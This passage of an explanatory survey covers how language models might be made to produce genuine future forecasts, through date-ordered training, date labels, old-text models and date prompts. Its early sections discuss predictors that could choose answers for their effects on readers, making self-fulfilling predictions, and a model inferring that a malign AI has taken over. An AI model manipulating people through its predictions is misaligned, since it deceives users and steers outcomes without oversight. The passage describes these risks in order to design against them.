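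The answer of 100 is safe in that the predictor did not choose it for its effects, but it is wrong about the world in which people read it. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) makes this objection to counterfactual questions in general. Anyone who asks the question and reads the answer already knows that the assumption is false.

Hubinger and colleagues also argue that because people rarely ignore a powerful predictor, a prompt in which they do might be evidence to a language model that a malign AI has taken over. Users could make ignoring an answer less suspicious by committing to ignore some answers at random. Even then, other predictors might predict the hidden answer and use it to influence people.

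### Why the predictor has to know its own date

Questions about the past avoid this problem only if the model places the present later than the date in question. If a model running in 2026 treats the current year as 2019, it will treat a question about a 2020 share price as a question about the future. It could then choose an answer for its expected effect on investors, even though a prediction made in 2026 cannot change a 2020 price.

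This requirement is stricter than the one for simulating an imagined world without AI. Hubinger and colleagues note that the method should work there whether or not the model believes it is in the imagined world, because nobody in that world reads its predictions. When the model simulates the past, a mistake about its own date brings back the incentive that the user was trying to remove.

Training only on old data makes such a mistake easier to make. A model whose data ends in 2015 has little reason to think it is running in 2026 rather than 2016. Users could state the date in the prompt, but van Adrichem and colleagues' results suggest that a model can repeat a stated year while other parts of its behavior still follow its training data.

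A model that does recognize its situation creates another problem. Its own existence is evidence about the future that no old document contains. Hubinger and colleagues add that the model might draw conclusions from its size, its design and the amount of data it was trained on. It could assume that every history must lead to these facts. Given a 2016 ban on machine-learning research, for example, it might predict that the ban soon failed or that a secret laboratory carried on. The imagined world would then contain the predictor that the user wanted to exclude.

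Asking only about the period before the model existed does not fully prevent self-fulfilling predictions, because the model might have been built years earlier in a world where AI research went faster. It might then make predictions that would fulfill themselves in that world but not in ours. Hubinger and colleagues consider this potentially acceptable, unless the model finds predictions that fulfill themselves across many worlds. A model might also reason that similar predictors will give similar answers, which could recreate the problem even in a world where the model itself doesn't exist. They therefore think it will probably be necessary to imagine worlds with no powerful AI.

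The more recent *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) tries to make safety depend less on what the model believes about its place in time. It proposes training a predictor on a fixed dataset and never rewarding it for the effects of its answers. The design records most sources as claims that somebody made, with labels such as the author and date. To make a prediction that people will read, the system works out what would happen if it published each possible answer. Separate code then chooses among the self-consistent answers by explicit rules that people can inspect.

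This would let a predictor consider its own influence without being trained to use it. It would not settle which self-consistent answer is best, since people would have to write the rules. Bengio and colleagues also give requirements for turning ordinary text into labeled claims but no finished algorithm, so they have not yet shown that developers can build such a predictor.

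## Ways to obtain a forecast, and how they have fared

Hubinger and colleagues considered it quite likely that developers could train models to make real forecasts, even if ordinary pre-training doesn't lead to them. They mainly proposed putting the training data in date order and labeling each document with its date. They also mentioned filtering the data and fine-tuning on simulated future text. Users who can't retrain a model can only change the prompt.

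### Training in date order

Developers normally shuffle their training text. If they sorted it by date, the model would always be learning to predict text written later than what it had already seen, as in the video case. A request for next month's news would then resemble a task it had practiced throughout training.

Hubinger and colleagues worry that this would teach a model to predict only a short time ahead. If the data arrive day by day, the model predicts one day ahead at each step. Developers could use five-year gaps instead, but thirty years of text contains only six such gaps. A model that reliably predicted a minute ahead might be a good starting point for longer forecasts, but Hubinger and colleagues don't assume that it would generalize to longer periods on its own.

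Recent experiments point to another weakness. For *Specialists Learn Faster*, Zhao and Zhu (2026) invented 25,000 people and wrote dated records of their studies, jobs and home towns from 2000 to 2024. They trained small models on the same records, either shuffled or in date order. Models trained on shuffled records could answer questions about any period, while those trained in date order did best on the latest period and quickly forgot earlier ones.

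The date-ordered models also made little use of the year printed in each record. Write $I$ for a person and an attribute, such as someone's employer, $Y$ for the year and $V$ for the correct value. The most that a model can reduce its prediction error by using the year is

$$R = \min L_{\text{without year}} - \min L_{\text{with year}} = \mathrm{MI}(V; Y \mid I),$$

where $L$ is the average error and the right-hand side, the conditional mutual information, measures how much the year reveals about the value once the person and attribute are known. Suppose somebody changed employers in 2013. In shuffled data both employers keep appearing, so the model needs the year to choose between them. In date order, nearly all the recent records name the same employer, and repeating it works whatever the year. Zhao and Zhu found that $R$ was close to zero over such stretches of training.

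A model trained this way may learn only that the next period will look like the last one, which is a sensible forecast for next month but a poor one for 2050. Real text contains trends that invented careers don't, so a model might learn more from it. The clear benefit in the experiment was that the date-ordered models needed 27% to 58% fewer training steps to learn a new fact.

Pilchen, Fabre and colleagues (2026) moved to real text in *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training*. They trained models with 6 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers) on successive snapshots of the web, and wrote over 7,000 questions to test whether models connect facts with the right period. The questions still test knowledge of the past rather than forecasting. *Fresh in memory* (2025) found that models keep an internal record of when they learned something during fine-tuning,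 and that the record survives long training on shuffled data. If training followed the calendar, this record might also serve as a timeline, which could help with forecasting. It isn't known whether such a record forms when a model is trained from scratch.

*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) reports that models get steadily worse at predicting web text as the gap between the training and test dates grows. The loss is larger when a model trained on older text is tested on newer text than in the reverse case. There is no sudden drop, which is mildly encouraging for forecasts a year or two ahead.

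### Models trained only on old text

If a model's training text ends decades ago, researchers can compare its predictions with what happened afterward. *Time Machine GPT* (2024) introduced a series of models with strict date limits on their training text. In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) started from early models and added newer text in stages.

*Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) checks for leaks of later data by listing three presidents with the years they took office and asking for the next name. A model should fail if the election came after its cutoff, but its wrong answer can still show whether it made a plausible forecast. For the president who took office in 2021, GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, answered "George W.", whereas a forecaster in 2019 would have named Donald Trump or one of the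 leading Democrats.

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained talkie, the largest model of this kind when it was released, on text from before 1931. *Introducing talkie* describes a test that used short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events and measured how improbable each one was under the model, in bits per byte. Scores rose for events after 1930, especially those in the 1950s and 1960s, and then leveled off. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) found a similar rise for three models trained on old text, including its own TypewriterLM. A modern model's scores stayed roughly flat, so the descriptions of later events were not inherently harder to predict.

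These scores show that later events departed from the models' predictions, but not what the models would forecast for a given year. Luo and colleagues' prompt puts the year after the description, so the model predicts the description before it reaches the date.

Asking the model about a later year is more direct. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that the chat version of talkie described a 2026 in which steamships connect London and New York in ten days. Fast liners already crossed the Atlantic in under a week in 1930, so this answer looks more like an imitation of older writing about the future than a projection from 1930. The model's answer about a second world war was more like a forecast. It described one as unlikely because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away", but named China and Japan as a possible flashpoint. These are single answers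 from a model far weaker than current ones.

Training on old text also limits how capable such models can be. Levine and colleagues trained a model on modern text with the same design and amount of computation as talkie, and talkie did worse on standard tests. Leaving out questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halved the difference, and poor transcription probably explains part of the rest. The researchers estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. This partly answers Jermyn's concern about the shortage of text from before the internet, but a model at that level would not produce advanced research.

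### Labeling documents with their dates

Date metadata gives the model a label for when each document was written, separate from any date in the text. A story set in 2050 but published in 2024 would be labeled 2024. To get a forecast, users could supply a 2050 label and the web address of a reliable source, and ask the model to generate the page.

The earlier calculation put the odds of an authentic 2050 page at 1 to 10 after a sober opening. Suppose now that every authentic page would carry a genuine-looking 2050 label $t$, but only 1 in 1,000 present-day imitations would, because someone had mislabeled them. Then

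$$\frac{P(F \mid x,t)}{P(C \mid x,t)} = \frac{1}{10} \times \frac{1}{1/1000} = 100.$$

The probability of a forecast rises from about 9% to about 99%. A present-day author can control the style of a page but not a label that the developers add.

The result depends on the error rate. If 1 in 10 imitations carried a false 2050 label, the odds would only be even. If the model assigned zero probability to collecting pages from 2050, it would treat the label as a mistake however rare mistakes were.

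Date labels in training data are sometimes wrong. Luo and colleagues traced some of TypewriterLM's knowledge of events after 1913 to library records that dated every volume of a journal to the journal's first year of publication. As a result, the model could mention the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Levine and colleagues also list faulty dates among the ways later text can get into the training data of a model meant to learn only from old text. A model trained on such labels should allow for errors in them.

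Hubinger and colleagues therefore suggest that developers commit to making every training label as genuine as they can, and make this commitment obvious to the model. Users could still type a false 2050 label into a prompt, because the camera records only how the training data were collected. Developers would break the commitment if they later trained on those prompts without removing the false labels.

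The labels could also show what the model infers about a page. Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds suggested inserting them at random points in the training text, with the date and web address in random order. A user could then give the model a page, add the marker that opens a label, and read the probabilities the model assigns to different dates. For a page dated 2050, this would be a much more direct test than asking a chat model whether an article is authentic.

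The best-known experiment with date labels is older than these proposals. In *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) trained models on news from 2010 to 2018. They tested them on filling in missing names and dates in news stories, and on facts that change, such as which club a footballer plays for. One model had no date labels, one had a year at the start of each example, and a third system used a separate model for each year. The scores, out of 100, measure overlap with the correct answer.

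| Training method | News, 2010–18 | News, 2019–20 | Changing facts, 2010–18 | Changing facts, 2019–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No date labels | 30.6 | 27.8 | 28.1 | 19.8 |
| Separate model for each year | 33.4 | 26.7 | 28.5 | 21.8 |
| Year label | 32.1 | 29.5 | 29.6 | 22.2 |

The model with year labels did best on both tests for the later years. Dhingra and colleagues also report signs that its uncertainty about more distant years grew fastest for facts that change often, as it should. These results are evidence that labels help a model with dates beyond its training data. But the improvement was small, the later years were only a year or two past that data, and all the models started from one already trained on web text up to April 2019.

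A separate model for each year helps less because no model exists for a future year. Dhingra and colleagues used the 2018 model for every later date. *TiMoE* (2025) combines models from several periods, leaving out any trained on data later than the question's date. For a question dated 2050, it would use all of them, but none would have a special way to project forward.

Later work on metadata has mostly had other aims. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) studies its effect on ordinary tasks at modern scale. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found, using artificial languages, that labels can make a model worse at inferring hidden properties of a text from a short passage. A model trained with date labels could therefore be worse at working out when an unlabeled page was written. Training on a mix of labeled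 and unlabeled text might help.

Zhao and Zhu's results also suggest that date labels and date-ordered training may interfere with each other. A model has to learn what the year labels mean when its training text is shuffled, but can ignore them when the text is in date order. Developers who want to use both methods may need to train on shuffled, labeled text first and then on newer text in date order.

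### Filtering and simulated future data

Instead of adding labels, developers could remove the text that makes a prompt implausible. For example, they could delete documents showing that nobody has solved alignment, so that a page with a solution would be less implausible. Hubinger and colleagues point out that the model might learn to model the filtering. It would then predict as if the missing documents existed but were kept out of its data, and the solution would be as implausible as before.

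Old-text models, whose developers filter out everything after a certain year, suggest how this can happen. Luo and colleagues note that a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 still produces the words "Digitized by Google". The model had learned to predict scanned copies of old books, including traces of the scanning. A more careful filter would remove that phrase, but a capable model might detect subtler traces.

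Developers could also generate the missing future data. A model would write many pages dated after its cutoff, and a discriminator, a second model trained to tell real documents from generated ones, would select the most convincing. Developers would then fine-tune the first model on those pages. Hubinger and colleagues suggest this experiment but report no results.

The discriminator has no real pages from 2050 to learn from. It may favor pages that look like today's writing, which would reinforce the counterfactual present, or reject every page with a future date, as GPT-3.5 often did in the 2023 authenticity tests. Developers could instead have a model with data up to 2022 write pages for 2024, and train the discriminator to compare them with real 2024 pages. That would teach it something about good two-year predictions, though it would still have to generalize to longer ones.

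### Stating the date in the prompt

The easiest remedy is to tell the model what year it is. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested this with their verb-tense measure. That measure had missed the training cutoff by less than a year on average, compared with 2.71 years for an older method based on how well models predict dated text.

They fine-tuned OLMo2-1B, a small model, on examples that gave the year in its standing instructions, and tested it with 351 years from 1900 to 2250. The stated year usually changed the model's answer but hardly ever its verb tense, which implied a year between 2019 and 2030 whatever year they stated.

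Larger models weren't consistently better at matching verb tense to the stated year. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.5-9B both always gave the stated year when asked, but the larger model's tense matched in 53.3% of cases, the best result, and the smaller one's in only 1.1%. Google's Gemma3-4B matched in 39.9%, more than the larger Gemma models.

Van Adrichem and colleagues also fine-tuned OLMo2-1B for eight target years, using data in which they had shifted every year by a fixed amount. When asked the year, the models always answered within one year of the target, but the year implied by their use of tense matched exactly only for 2029. It came fairly close for 2041 and 2058, at 2040 and 2050, but the models' tense probabilities across all years fitted those two targets worse than equal probabilities would have. The tense-implied year stayed at 2020 for the four past targets and was 2022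 for the 2223 target.

Editing the model's internal numbers directly worked better for tense, bringing the date implied by the model's tense within six years of all eight targets. But the edited models still answered 2022 or 2023 when asked for the current year. A developer who changes one of these behaviors can't assume that the other will change too.

Verb tense is only indirect evidence about forecasting. A model could write "In 2050 there are" and continue with ideas from 2025, or write "In 2050 there will be" and follow it with an excellent forecast.

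Moving the date backwards also lets researchers check the content. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, told models to answer as if their knowledge ended in an earlier year. On average, the instruction worked for 82.5% of direct questions about facts and 70.0% of questions about word meanings, but only 19.2% of questions where the model had to work out the consequences of not knowing something. For example, a model with a 2018 cutoff should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, because it has no information about the pandemic that delayed them to 2021.

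Models trained to reason step by step before answering did much better on these last questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on about 70% and OpenAI's o3 on about half, compared with under a fifth on average for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o. Forecasting also requires a model to work out what follows from a changed date, so reasoning may help there too. However, the test is fairly easy, because each question about consequences offers only two answers.

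In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) gave three models US figures for interest rates, growth and inflation and asked for forecasts a year ahead. One prompt gave the figures their true date, between 2005 and 2025, and the other dated them February 2030. Both prompts told the model to use no other knowledge from the three years before the true date or later. If the models had followed this instruction, the two sets of forecasts should have matched.

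All three models failed the test. Given figures from November 2008, they forecast lower growth, inflation and interest rates when the stated date was the true one than when it was 2030, mostly because they recognized the start of a recession. Given figures from May 2021, they forecast faster growth with the true date because they recognized the recovery from the pandemic. They also failed a second version of the test that allowed them to use knowledge up to the true date.

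A future date in a prompt can therefore sensibly change a model's predictions by making it rely less on its memory of a particular period. The model was not really forecasting 2030, though, because the prompt supplied the state of the economy and the model only had to predict one year beyond it. When Eliseev and Seleznev tried different future dates up to 2035 with the same figures, the forecasts usually changed much less. The models seem to have treated these dates as largely interchangeable, which is reasonable for this task but would be a serious fault in a page about the research of 2035.

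### Forecasting contests

Answering a direct question about the future differs from continuing a page. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs contests in which people and bots estimate the probability of future events, such as a central bank raising interest rates by August.

A bot that did well in such a contest would show that it can forecast, but it wouldn't need to treat any text as coming from the future. A skilled forecaster writing today can give a probability, so a model that only ever simulates counterfactual presents could answer just as well by predicting what that forecaster would write.

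To continue a document dated 2050, a predictor has to write as if 2050 were the present and fill in thousands of details that fit together. Forecasting contest questions resolve within months, so developers can find out which methods work, but nobody can check a page from 2050 for decades. A page meant to supply future research also has to contain the research itself, whereas a forecaster can give a 30% chance that mathematicians will prove a certain theorem by 2050 without any idea how the proof would go.
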